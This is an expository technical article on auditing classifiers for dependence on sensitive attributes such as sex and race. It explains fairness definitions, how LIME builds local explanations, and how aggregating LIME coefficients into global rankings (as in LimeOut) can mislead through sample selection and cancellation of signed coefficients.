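# Auditing classifiers for reliance on sensitive attributes with global rankings built from LIME explanations

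## What it means for a classifier to depend on a sensitive attribute

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. Auditors check whether a classifier relies on sensitive attributes, which are characteristics such as sex or race that they judge should play no part in the output. One way to check is to rank the classifier's inputs by importance and look for sensitive attributes near the top.

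Suppose an auditor uses LIME explanations to build a global ranking of the features in a lender's model. Income ranks first, followed by existing debt, years in the current job, and sex. What this ranking shows is not obvious, although it looks damning. The model might refuse a woman and approve a man with an otherwise identical file. The ranking does not establish that the lender approves fewer women than men, which is a separate claim and could be false.

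In *LIMEOUT*, Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli (2020) got a ranking much like this one from a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees. It used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours ranked highest. Sex was fourth, with marital status and race just below it. Under their method, LimeOut, a ranking like that is grounds for calling the classifier unfair.

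Each input variable of a classifier is called a feature. The auditor often has only black-box access, so she can submit inputs and read the outputs but cannot look inside the classifier. LimeOut therefore builds its ranking from LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, also explains one prediction at a time. It divides the prediction among the features using Shapley values, a game-theory rule for sharing a joint gain. Each feature's share is the effect of adding it on the output, averaged over every possible order of adding the features. The shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction.

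### Dependence, proxies and unequal decisions

Let $f(a, x)$ be the classifier's output when the sensitive attribute has the value $a$ and the other inputs have the values $x$. The classifier depends on the attribute if $f(a, x) \neq f(a', x)$ for some $x$ and some pair of values $a$ and $a'$. In other words, changing the attribute while holding every other input fixed changes the output for at least some applicants.

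Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, study a classifier's dependence on a feature under the name "feature sensitivity". They measure it as the probability that a random pair of inputs, differing only in that feature, gets two different predictions. "Sensitive" here describes how the model responds, not whether using the feature is wrong. An auditor with black-box access can search for such pairs by testing random ones. If 1 percent of pairs get different predictions, testing about 300 gives her a 95 percent chance of finding one. A count of changed decisions would miss dependence that shifts only the model's probabilities, such as when changing the feature lowers an applicant's approval probability from 0.71 to 0.66 but leaves the decision the same.

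A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a sensitive attribute. Zip code is the usual example, as a proxy for race, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) gives height as another example of a proxy. In the census data, the "relationship" feature, which LimeOut's makers did not count as sensitive, can take the value "husband", which reveals both sex and marital status. In a sample explanation from *Making ML models fairer through explanations* (Alves, Bhargava and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to LimeOut, "husband" contributes 0.15 toward a prediction of high income.

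Whether groups receive different decisions is a question about outputs alone, and an auditor can answer it without knowing which features the model uses.

An invented example shows how the three claims differ. Three lenders, Ash, Birch and Cedar, receive applications from the same 100 women and 100 men. Half of each sex wants a car loan and half a home-repair loan. Half of each sex wants a short repayment term and half a long one. But 80 of the men want either a short car loan or a long repair loan, compared with 20 of the women. Sixty women and 20 men have a gap in their employment record, and within each sex these gaps are equally common among car and repair applicants.

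| Lender and rule | Women approved | Men approved | Depends on sex | Uses a proxy for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash: repair loans for women, car loans for men | 50 | 50 | yes | no |
| Birch: repair loans for people with an employment gap, car loans for people without one | 50 | 50 | no | yes |
| Cedar: short car loans and long repair loans, for anyone | 20 | 80 | no | no single feature |

Changing the applicants' recorded sex would reverse the classifier Ash's decision on all 200 of them, yet Ash approves women and men at the same rate. Birch also approves both at the same rate and has no access to sex, but its decisions depend on a feature that is three times as common among women. Cedar approves four times as many men as women, although neither loan purpose nor repayment term alone gives it any information about an applicant's sex.

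Cedar's rule had to be contrived. A model that does not take sex as an input can approve women and men at different rates only if its inputs, taken together, are distributed differently in the two groups. In practice, one of those inputs, such as income, is usually a proxy on its own, so unequal decisions and proxies tend to occur together and are easy to confuse with each other and with dependence. Searching for sex in a ranked list of features could at best detect Ash.

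### Process fairness and fairness through unawareness

LimeOut aims at process fairness, which judges a classifier by the inputs it uses. The idea goes back to 2016, when Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, objected that earlier definitions of fairness looked only at decisions. Their own definition works like a vote. If $U$ is the set of people consulted and $U_f$ is the subset who consider feature $f$ fair to use, then a classifier with the feature set $F$ has process fairness

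$$\frac{\left|\bigcap_{f \in F} U_f\right|}{|U|},$$

the share of people who accept every one of its features. A single unpopular feature drags the whole score down.

They tested this on predicting reoffending, with 100 American crowd workers and nine features from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Of the workers, 95 percent thought it fair to use the number of prior offenses and 21 percent thought it fair to use race, so no classifier with race among its inputs could have a process fairness above 0.21. The researchers then trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible subsets of the features. The most accurate was right 68 percent of the time and had a process fairness of 0.12. The fairest used only the number of prior offenses, had a process fairness of 0.95 and was right 63 percent of the time.

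Two years later, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues doubled the number of workers and added data on police stops in New York. They also listed reasons a feature might be unfair to use: the person did not choose it, nobody can measure it reliably, it invades privacy, or it does not causally affect the outcome. They equated a breach of process fairness with direct discrimination and a breach of outcome fairness with indirect discrimination.

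Bhargava and colleagues cite this work and keep the term "process fairness", but they test something different. Their version requires that the algorithm use no sensitive features when it makes a prediction. This replaces the vote with a yes-or-no list, the kind of binary marking that the 2018 paper set out to improve on. They also change the meaning of "use". For Grgić-Hlača and her coauthors, a classifier uses race if race is among its inputs, whatever weight it receives. LimeOut measures how much a feature contributes to predictions, so a classifier that receives race and ignores it should pass. The audit needs an explanation method because of this second change, since a list of inputs would be enough to check for use in the older sense.

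The simplest way to comply with a ban on using a sensitive attribute is to delete it from the classifier's inputs. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines fairness through unawareness as the condition that an algorithm does not explicitly use any protected attribute. Birch, a lender, meets this condition. The weakness of the condition is that a classifier can meet it and still depend on a protected attribute through proxies, which are other features correlated with that attribute.

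In their best-known example, the fairer model depends on the sensitive attribute. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of a certain race prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer prices on car color alone, it satisfies unawareness but overcharges that group. Suppose color $X$ is a linear function of race $A$ and aggressiveness $U$, so that $X = \alpha A + \beta U$. Then $U = (X - \alpha A)/\beta$, and a regression on color and race together recovers aggressiveness, which causes accidents. This model is fairer because it uses race to subtract the part of color that race explains. An audit that detected dependence perfectly would still flag it and pass the model that overcharges.

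The test for dependence changes race while holding car color fixed, but Kusner and colleagues reach their verdict with a counterfactual in which changing race also changes everything race causes, including car color. Their verdict relies on an assumed causal model, and a real insurer would struggle to prove that race enters its prices only as a correction. Still, the example shows that prices can depend on race without disadvantaging people because of their race.

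### Measures of outcome fairness

Outcome fairness compares decisions or error rates between groups. Let $\hat{Y} = 1$ stand for approval and $Y = 1$ for an applicant who would repay, and let $u$ and $p$ be the groups that the auditor regards as unprivileged and privileged. Alves and colleagues, who scored LimeOut's output on several such measures, define demographic parity as a difference in approval rates:

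$$DP = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid u) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid p).$$

Disparate impact is the ratio of the same two rates:

$$DI = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid u)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid p)}.$$

Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay:

$$EO = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, u) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, p).$$

When the groups are treated equally, the demographic parity difference and equal opportunity difference are 0, and the disparate impact ratio is 1. With women as the unprivileged group, Cedar has a demographic parity difference of −0.6 and a disparate impact of 0.25. If the 100 people it approves are exactly those who would repay, its equal opportunity difference is 0, so its decisions are unfair by the first two measures and fair by the third. Ash has a demographic parity difference of 0 and a disparate impact of 1, even though it is the only one of the three lenders that depends on sex.

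American credit law treats the three claims differently, and a final rule issued in April 2026 by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, widened the differences. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows statistical credit-scoring systems to use age as a variable under certain conditions, but bars every other "prohibited basis", including race, sex and marital status. It covers proxies only if a creditor designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. For unequal decisions, the rule removed the "effects test", which the regulation had recognized since 1977. Under that test, a neutral policy could count as discrimination because of its results.

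The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed suit on October 29 to challenge the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The Supreme Court has accepted claims based on effects under a separate statute, the Fair Housing Act. Under the amended credit rule, though, a lender like Ash faces the most legal risk and a lender like Cedar faces very little.

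### Who decides what counts as sensitive

All of these definitions require someone to supply a list of sensitive attributes. Kusner and colleagues take the list as given, while LimeOut leaves it to the user. When *Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms in Demography* (2022) applied LimeOut to population data, a professional demographer picked the sensitive features.

Some choices of sensitive attribute are easier to defend than others. Bhargava and colleagues count marital status as sensitive in the census data, along with race and sex. In the United States, a lender would have to do the same, because the law prohibits basing credit decisions on marital status. But the census task is to predict income, and married and unmarried people may well differ in income for reasons unrelated to discrimination.

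Their second dataset, on German credit applicants, records whether a person has a registered telephone number. They count this as sensitive too, on privacy grounds, because someone may prefer not to share a number. That is a fair concern, but discrimination law does not usually protect people without a registered telephone as a group, and a bank could reply that it needs to reach its borrowers. Telephone ranks fifth for one of their German credit models. If it is not counted as sensitive, the number of sensitive attributes in the top ten falls from three to two.

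Neither LimeOut paper counts age as sensitive in the census data, although age ranks eighth in the random forest's global ranking, in which sex ranks fourth. Counting age as sensitive would raise the number of sensitive attributes in that top ten from the three that Bhargava and colleagues found to four.

Asking the public does not produce a stable list of sensitive attributes either. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, ask whether it is fair to use a particular feature in a particular scenario. Answers vary even within one scenario. In the 2016 survey on reoffending, 26 percent of workers thought it fair to use gender, but the share was 55 percent when the question specified that gender made the estimate more accurate.

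## How LIME explains a single prediction

An auditor with a list of sensitive attributes still has to find out how much the classifier relies on them. LimeOut does this with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited the 2016 paper by January 2025.

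LIME takes one record, generates thousands of altered versions of it, runs them through the classifier and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model only has to approximate the classifier near the original record, which is why the explanation is called "local". A classifier can be too complicated for a linear model to describe overall and still be roughly linear for people who resemble a given applicant.

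Consider an invented applicant, a man who earns $70,000 a year and has no gap in his employment record. The classifier uses only sex, income and employment gaps, and gives him a 0.80 probability of approval. The auditor wants to know how much of that probability is due to his sex.

### Altered records

LIME first needs a table of example records. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, note that these need not be the records that trained the classifier, so an outside auditor can supply her own. For a numerical feature such as income, LIME splits the range at the quartiles into four bins, each holding a quarter of the records, and stores each bin's mean and standard deviation. For a categorical feature such as sex, it stores how often each value occurs. If the income quartiles are $30,000, $45,000 and $60,000, the applicant is in the top bin, along with everyone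 else who earns more than $60,000.

Some features get fewer than four bins. In the census data, more than three quarters of people have no capital gains, so all three quartiles are zero and LIME makes only two bins, one for people with gains and one for people without.

Next, LIME generates altered records, 5,000 by default. It redraws every feature, so a record keeps one of the applicant's values only by chance. For a categorical feature, it picks a value at random according to the stored frequencies. For a numerical feature, it picks a bin and draws a number from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges. It draws each feature independently, so correlations in the real data disappear and some altered records describe people who could not exist.

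LIME then queries the classifier with each altered record and stores the probability it returns. An auditor who can see only approvals and refusals could use 1s and 0s instead, since Ribeiro and colleagues' definition allows either.

LIME fits the linear model to a row of 1s and 0s for each altered record, rather than the record's original values. A feature gets a 1 if its value is the same as the applicant's or in the same bin, and a 0 otherwise. An income of $85,000 gets a 1 because it is in the applicant's bin, while incomes of $52,000 and $21,000 both get a 0. The applicant's own record, which LIME includes in the sample, is all 1s.

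### The objective

Write $f$ for the classifier's output, $x$ for the original record, $z$ for an altered record and $z'$ for its row of marks. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of $f(x)$ as

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $G$ is the set of models that are simple enough to serve as explanations, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly a candidate $g$ matches the classifier near $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. For tabular data, $g$ is a linear function of the marks,

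$$g(z') = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z'_j,$$

and the mismatch is a weighted sum of squared errors over every record $z$ in the sample:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big[f(z) - g(z')\big]^2.$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for records closer to the original. The penalty $\Omega$ is infinite for any model with more than $K$ nonzero coefficients, so an explanation can include at most $K$ features.

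Finding the best $K$ features exactly is intractable, so LIME approximates the answer by choosing the features first and then fitting the coefficients. In the 2016 paper, LIME chooses them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. By default, the software package instead uses one of two methods, depending on $K$. If $K$ is 6 or less, it adds features one at a time, each time taking the one that most improves the fit. If $K$ is larger, it fits a model with all the features and keeps the $K$ with the largest coefficients.

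The package fits the final coefficients with ridge regression, which shrinks them slightly toward zero. Garreau and von Luxburg found virtually no difference between this and ordinary least squares with 5,000 samples and a reasonable kernel width.

### The kernel and its default width

The weights come from an exponential kernel:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

$D$ is the distance between the two records and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. When LIME has binned the numerical features, it measures distance between rows of marks, so $D^2$ is the number of features marked 0. The minus sign makes the weight fall as the distance grows. Bhargava and colleagues print the formula without it, which would give the most weight to the records least like the applicant. This is almost certainly a misprint, since they describe the weights as a measure of proximity.

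The LIME code takes the square root of this expression, which puts a 2 in front of $\sigma^2$. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) gives the kernel in that form, $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, as do Garreau and von Luxburg. A width of 3 in the package therefore corresponds to a width of about 4.2 in the original formula.

Published accounts also disagree about the default width. The reference documentation for the LIME package gives it as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and the code computes exactly that. Stadler and colleagues report the same value. Garreau and von Luxburg put the 0.75 inside the square root, and Bhargava and colleagues leave the square root out. For a dataset with 14 features, as the census data has, the three versions work out as follows, using the kernel in the code:

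| Default width for $d$ features | Stated by | Width when $d = 14$ | Weight of a record that differs in all 14 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.75\sqrt{d}$ | LIME's code and documentation; Stadler and colleagues | 2.81 | 0.41 |
| $\sqrt{0.75d}$ | Garreau and von Luxburg | 3.24 | 0.51 |
| $0.75d$ | Bhargava and colleagues | 10.5 | 0.94 |

The first row is the one to use. An auditor who entered the width from the third row would weight all the altered records almost equally.

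Even the correct default is not very local. A record that differs from the original in every feature has $D^2 = d$, so it gets the lowest possible weight, $\exp(-d/(2 \times 0.5625d))$, or 0.41, however many features there are. Most altered records are also quite unlike the original. If all 14 features were numerical and divided into quartiles, an altered record would match the original on 3.5 of them on average.

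### A worked example

Suppose LIME draws only eight records for the applicant, and they happen to include each combination of marks once. The classifier uses a rule the auditor does not know. It starts at 0.30, adds 0.10 for having no employment gap and adds 0.20 for an income above $60,000. It also adds 0.10 for being a man, or 0.20 if the man earns more than $60,000. With three features, the default width is $0.75\sqrt{3}$, or 1.30, and each 0 in a record multiplies that record's weight by 0.74.

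| Record | Sex | Income | Gap | Approval probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, $70,000, no gap (the applicant) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Woman, $85,000, no gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Man, $38,000, no gap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Man, $64,000, gap | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Woman, $52,000, no gap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Woman, $72,000, gap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
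| Man, $21,000, gap | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Woman, $41,000, gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Because every combination appears once, the three columns of marks are uncorrelated after weighting. Each coefficient is then just the weighted average output of the records marked 1 minus that of the records marked 0. For sex, the four men average

$$\frac{1.00(0.80) + 0.74(0.50) + 0.74(0.70) + 0.55(0.40)}{1.00 + 0.74 + 0.74 + 0.55} \approx 0.629,$$

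and the four women average 0.472 by the same method. The difference is 0.157. Doing the same for the other two features gives the whole explanation:

$$g(z') = 0.267 + 0.157\,z'_{\text{sex}} + 0.257\,z'_{\text{income}} + 0.100\,z'_{\text{gap}}.$$

This leaves out the ridge penalty, which would shrink every coefficient by 44 percent in a sample of eight but is negligible in a sample of 5,000.

LIME would list income first, then sex, then the absence of an employment gap. For the applicant himself, all the marks are 1 and the linear model gives 0.78, close to the classifier's 0.80. The two differ because the effect of sex depends on income, which a sum of separate contributions cannot express. For the same reason, the coefficient for sex, 0.157, is smaller than the effect of changing this man's sex, which would lower his probability by 0.20, from 0.80 to 0.60. The coefficient also averages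 in altered records with lower incomes, for which being a man adds only 0.10.

LIME reports the linear model's fit as an $R^2$ score, the share of the weighted variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model accounts for. Here the score is 0.98. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly nonlinear even near the record, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit.

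The lender Ash approves repair loans for women and car loans for men. Suppose its applications record sex, loan purpose, repayment term and employment gap, and LIME explains the approval of a man who wants a car loan. His sex decides the outcome. But the altered records include plenty of both loan types, and being a man helps with car loans and hurts with repair loans, so the two effects nearly cancel. With a large sample and the default width, the coefficient for sex is 0.11. The $R^2$ score is 0.02, so an auditor who checks it will know to disregard the explanation.

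### What a coefficient means

A LIME coefficient describes the effect of having this person's value for an attribute rather than some other value, not the effect of the attribute in general. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. Fatigue presumably counts toward flu in that classifier, but this patient does not have it.

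Garreau and von Luxburg derived what the coefficients converge to as the sample grows. In the simplest case, when the kernel width is very large, the coefficient of feature $j$ is

$$w_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(z) \mid z'_j = 1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(z)\big]\Big),$$

where $p$ is the number of bins. A little algebra turns this into the average output for records in the person's bin minus the average output for records in all the other bins, which is how the worked example arrived at 0.157. The "husband" contribution of 0.15 in the explanation from Alves and colleagues has a similar reading. Among the altered records for that person, those with the value "husband" got a probability of high income roughly 15 percentage points higher than those with any other relationship.

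A classifier that favors men produces a positive coefficient for sex when the applicant is a man and a negative one when the applicant is a woman. For example, the classifier gives a probability of 0.60 to a woman who also earns $70,000 and has no employment gap. If LIME explains her prediction with the same eight records, the classifier's outputs do not change, but the marks for sex are reversed, because a record now gets a 1 if it describes a woman. The women's average of 0.472 minus the men's average of 0.629 gives a coefficient of −0.157. In this example, the man's and woman's coefficients add up to zero even though they describe the same dependence.

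The sign also depends on which class LIME explains. If the auditor asked for an explanation of refusal instead of approval, every coefficient for both applicants would change sign. The absolute values, which LIME uses to order the features in an explanation, would stay the same.

LIME's coefficients are harder to interpret for attributes with more than two values. The coefficient for a person's race compares that race with the average of the other races, weighted by how common each is in the example records. Suppose a classifier gives otherwise identical applicants from groups A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70, and that B and C are equally common. An applicant from group A gets a coefficient of zero for race because the other two groups average 0.60, while applicants from B and C get nonzero coefficients.

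Numerical features have the same problem in the middle of their range. If average approval probabilities in the four income bins are 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, an applicant in the top bin gets a coefficient of 0.20 for income, while one in the second bin gets −0.07. The classifier relies on income equally in both cases. So when an auditor compares the coefficients for sex and income, the result depends partly on how unusual the applicant's income is.

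Garreau and von Luxburg also proved two reassuring results for numerical features when there is no limit on the number of features kept. If the classifier is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the classifier's own. If the classifier doesn't use a feature, that feature's coefficient is zero apart from sampling noise. However, they also showed that, apart from this noise, the coefficients depend only on which bins a person falls into. Two men with no employment gap who earn $61,000 and $400,000 would get the same explanation, even if the classifier treated them very differently.

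### The settings

An auditor who runs LIME makes four main choices, whether or not she knows it, because the package has a default for each.

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 5,000 | How many altered records LIME sends to the classifier for each explanation |
| Kernel width | $0.75\sqrt{d}$ | How quickly a record loses weight as it differs in more features |
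| Binning | Quartiles | Which numerical values count as the same as the person's own |
| Number of features kept | 10 | How many features can appear in one explanation |

More samples reduce random variation between runs but require more queries. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop. Auditing a lender's model from outside could be much slower, since explaining 500 predictions at that sample size would take 2.5 million queries. *Green LIME* is an attempt to reduce the number of queries by choosing the altered records deliberately instead of at random.

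A narrower kernel makes the explanation more specific to the individual. In the worked example, as the width shrank toward zero, the coefficient for sex would approach 0.20, the true effect for this man; as the width grew very large, it would approach 0.15. But a narrow kernel leaves fewer records with substantial weight, and the right width depends on the shape of the classifier, which the auditor cannot see.

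The package can also bin numerical features by decile or place the cuts where they best separate the classes. Without binning, a numerical feature's coefficient is a slope, the change in output when the feature increases by one standard deviation. Stadler and colleagues prefer this because they think binning throws away information. Sex is still marked 0 or 1, however, so its coefficient and the coefficient for income then measure different kinds of change.

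LIME can leave a sensitive attribute out of an explanation because it limits the number of features it keeps. By default it keeps 10, so each person's explanation in the 14-feature census data omits four. If sex ranks eleventh for someone, it does not appear, even though its coefficient in a model with all 14 features would not have been zero. Raising the limit to 14 avoids this but makes the explanation longer.

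### Text

LIME can also explain text classifiers, using words as features. It needs no example records, because it alters a text by deleting words at random. It codes each word as 1 if it remains and 0 if it was deleted, so a word's coefficient is the effect of its presence compared with its absence. The package measures closeness by cosine distance, and its default kernel width of 25 is not comparable to the widths for tabular data. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the explanation gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheist class. An auditor could look for words such as "she" in the same way, but the coefficient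 would measure the effect of deleting "she", not of replacing it with "he".

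## How single explanations are combined into one ranking

A LIME explanation describes one prediction, but an auditor wants to judge the whole classifier. She can explain many predictions, combine the coefficients into one score per feature, and rank the features by score. The ranking depends on which predictions she explains and how she combines the coefficients, and changing only the method of combination can move sex from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

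There is no standard way to combine single LIME explanations into one global ranking. *Aggregated LIME for the global explainability of classification models*, a 2025 master's thesis from Kaunas University of Technology, still describes this kind of aggregation as "methodologically limited".

### Which predictions to explain

The simplest way to choose whose predictions to explain is to take a random sample. An average over a random sample is easy to interpret because it estimates the average over everyone the auditor could have drawn. FixOut, LimeOut's successor, works with SHAP and other explanation methods as well as LIME. In *FixOut*, Alves, Bhargava and colleagues (2020) chose people for their SHAP experiments with a simple sampling routine from the SHAP package. The software's tutorial, FixOut (2021), explains 500 predictions on the German credit data.

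LimeOut uses submodular pick instead. Ribeiro and colleagues designed this method for a person who is willing to read only a few explanations, one by one. It searches for a set of at most $B$ explanations that together include as many of the important features as possible.

The method starts by explaining all $n$ candidate predictions and arranging the results in a matrix $W$, with a row for each prediction and a column for each feature. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute value of feature $j$'s coefficient in explanation $i$, or 0 if the explanation omits the feature. Each feature then gets an importance score,

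$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}.$$

The coverage of a set $V$ of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them:

$$c(V, W, I) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\big]\, I_j.$$

Finding the set with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so submodular pick uses a greedy algorithm. At each step, it adds the explanation that increases coverage most, and it stops after $B$ explanations.

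Here is an invented example with four applicants and explanations limited to two features each.

| Applicant | Income | Sex | Debt | Employment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Importance $I_j$ | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A and D each cover income and sex, for a coverage of 1.50, which is more than B or C. If the algorithm takes A first, D adds nothing, B adds 0.50 for debt, and C adds 0.85 for debt and the employment gap. So it takes C next, and A and C together cover all four features.

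Coverage has diminishing returns, meaning that an explanation never adds more coverage to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the greedy algorithm reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible coverage. It does not guarantee that the chosen explanations represent the classifier accurately.

This matters because Bhargava and colleagues combine the chosen explanations into a ranking instead of showing them to a reader. In the example, the absolute coefficients for income add up to 0.83 over all four applicants, 2.4 times the sum for sex. Over A and C alone, they add up to 0.30, only 1.5 times the sum for sex. By avoiding repetition, submodular pick discards evidence that a classifier relies on income for most people and on the employment gap for few.

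The chosen explanations can also cover every column before the selection is finished. If the columns are the 14 features of the census data and each explanation keeps 10, two explanations may be enough. Every remaining candidate then adds zero to the objective, so the choice among them is arbitrary. The LIME package delays this by giving each value its own column, so that "sex = male" and "sex = female" count separately.

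Submodular pick also takes more computation, because it must explain all the candidates before choosing among them. By then the auditor has an importance score for every feature, based on more explanations than she will keep, so she could rank the features by that score and skip the picking. Bhargava and colleagues tried random selection and report that the relative importance of the features stayed similar.

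### Five ways to combine the coefficients

Let $w_{ij}$ be the signed coefficient of feature $j$ in the explanation for person $i$. The auditor could add up these coefficients as they are, average their absolute values, as the SHAP package does with SHAP values, or use LIME's importance score. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) proposed dividing the total by $n_j$, the number of explanations in which the feature has a nonzero coefficient. *NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2020) does the same, but first weights each coefficient by its share of the explanation it comes from.

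Suppose an audit covers two men, whose coefficients for sex are +0.30 and +0.25, and two women, whose coefficients for sex are −0.30 and −0.25. All four people have a coefficient of 0.10 for income.

| Rule | Score of feature $j$ | Sex | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed total | $\sum_i w_{ij}$ | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mean absolute value | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert w_{ij}\rvert$ | 0.275 | 0.10 |
| LIME's importance score | $\sqrt{\sum_i \lvert w_{ij}\rvert}$ | 1.05 | 0.63 |
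| Average importance (van der Linden and colleagues) | $\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i \lvert w_{ij}\rvert$ | 0.275 | 0.10 |
| NormLIME (Ahern and colleagues) | $\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_k \lvert w_{ik}\rvert}$ | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Sex matters more than income in all four explanations. It ranks first under every rule that uses absolute values and last when ranked by signed total.

The mean absolute value and LIME's score always produce the same ranking, because dividing by $n$ and taking a square root both preserve order. The square root matters only in submodular pick, where it reduces the advantage of the most important features. If every explanation includes every feature, average importance gives the same ranking too.

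### When positive and negative coefficients cancel

Suppose being a man raises everyone's approval probability by $\delta$. LIME gives each man a coefficient of $+\delta$ for sex and each woman $-\delta$, so a sample of $m$ men and $w$ women has a signed total of

$$\delta\,(m - w).$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, a sample of 70 men and 30 women gives a signed total of $14 - 6 = +8$. An even split gives 0 for the same classifier. The signed total therefore depends partly on the proportions of men and women in the sample. If an auditor repeatedly drew 100 people at random from an evenly split population, the total would vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 2, so its sign would be due to chance.

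The cancellation is worse for numerical features. A representative sample has a quarter of its people in each quartile bin, so the four bins' coefficients count equally. In the earlier example, where average approval probabilities rose from 0.40 to 0.70 across the income bins, the coefficients are −0.20, −0.07, +0.07 and +0.20, which add up to zero. With a very wide kernel, the four coefficients always cancel, however heavily the classifier relies on the feature, because each is proportional to the gap between its bin's average output and the mean of the four bin averages.

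A feature escapes cancellation if most people have the same value. Signed totals therefore favor lopsided features over evenly distributed ones.

#### Whether this affects LimeOut

Bhargava and colleagues do not state the rule they use to combine coefficients, nor do Alves and colleagues in their follow-up, so an auditor who wants to reuse LimeOut should confirm it in the code. The published results appear to be sums of signed coefficients. The tables list positive and negative contributions, ordered by absolute value. In the logistic regression on the census data, capital gains have a contribution of −23.79. A LIME coefficient for a probability is roughly a difference between two average probabilities, so it should lie between −1 and 1. A value of −23.79 cannot be an average of such coefficients, but it could be the sum of a few dozen or more.

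Results for FixOut also suggest that contributions are summed across explanations. In *Reducing Unintended Bias of ML Models on Tabular and Textual Data*, Alves, Amblard and colleagues (2021) varied the number of predictions they explained and reported the average contribution over 50 repetitions. On a dataset of law students, where the task is to predict who passes the bar exam, the contribution of race with LIME and random sampling was 6.31 when they explained 0.5 percent of the data and 129.13 when they explained 10 percent. The contribution grew by a factor of 20.5 as the sample grew by a factor of 20, whereas an average over the explanations would have stayed about the same.

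If LimeOut does use signed totals, that would help explain which features rank highest. Most people in the census data share the bin for no capital gains, so that feature's coefficients mostly have the same sign and cancel little. Capital gains and capital losses rank first and second for both classifiers that Bhargava and colleagues tested. Age, which is split into four bins of similar size, ranks eighth for both. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) ranked the features of another classifier trained on the same census data by mean absolute SHAP value, with age first and capital losses eighth. The classifiers and explanation methods differ, so cancellation may account for only part of this reversal.

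The German credit data allows an even closer comparison, between two attributes that Bhargava and colleagues count as sensitive. Of its 1,000 applicants, 963 have the same value for "foreign worker", while "telephone" divides them 596 to 404. If a classifier relied equally on both, the signed total for foreign worker in a representative sample would be 4.8 times as large, because the majority would outnumber the minority by 926 per 1,000 for foreign worker and by 192 for telephone. In the published table for logistic regression, the contributions are 5.40 and 1.35, a ratio of 4. The classifier may rely more on foreign worker status, but the table is not good evidence that it does.

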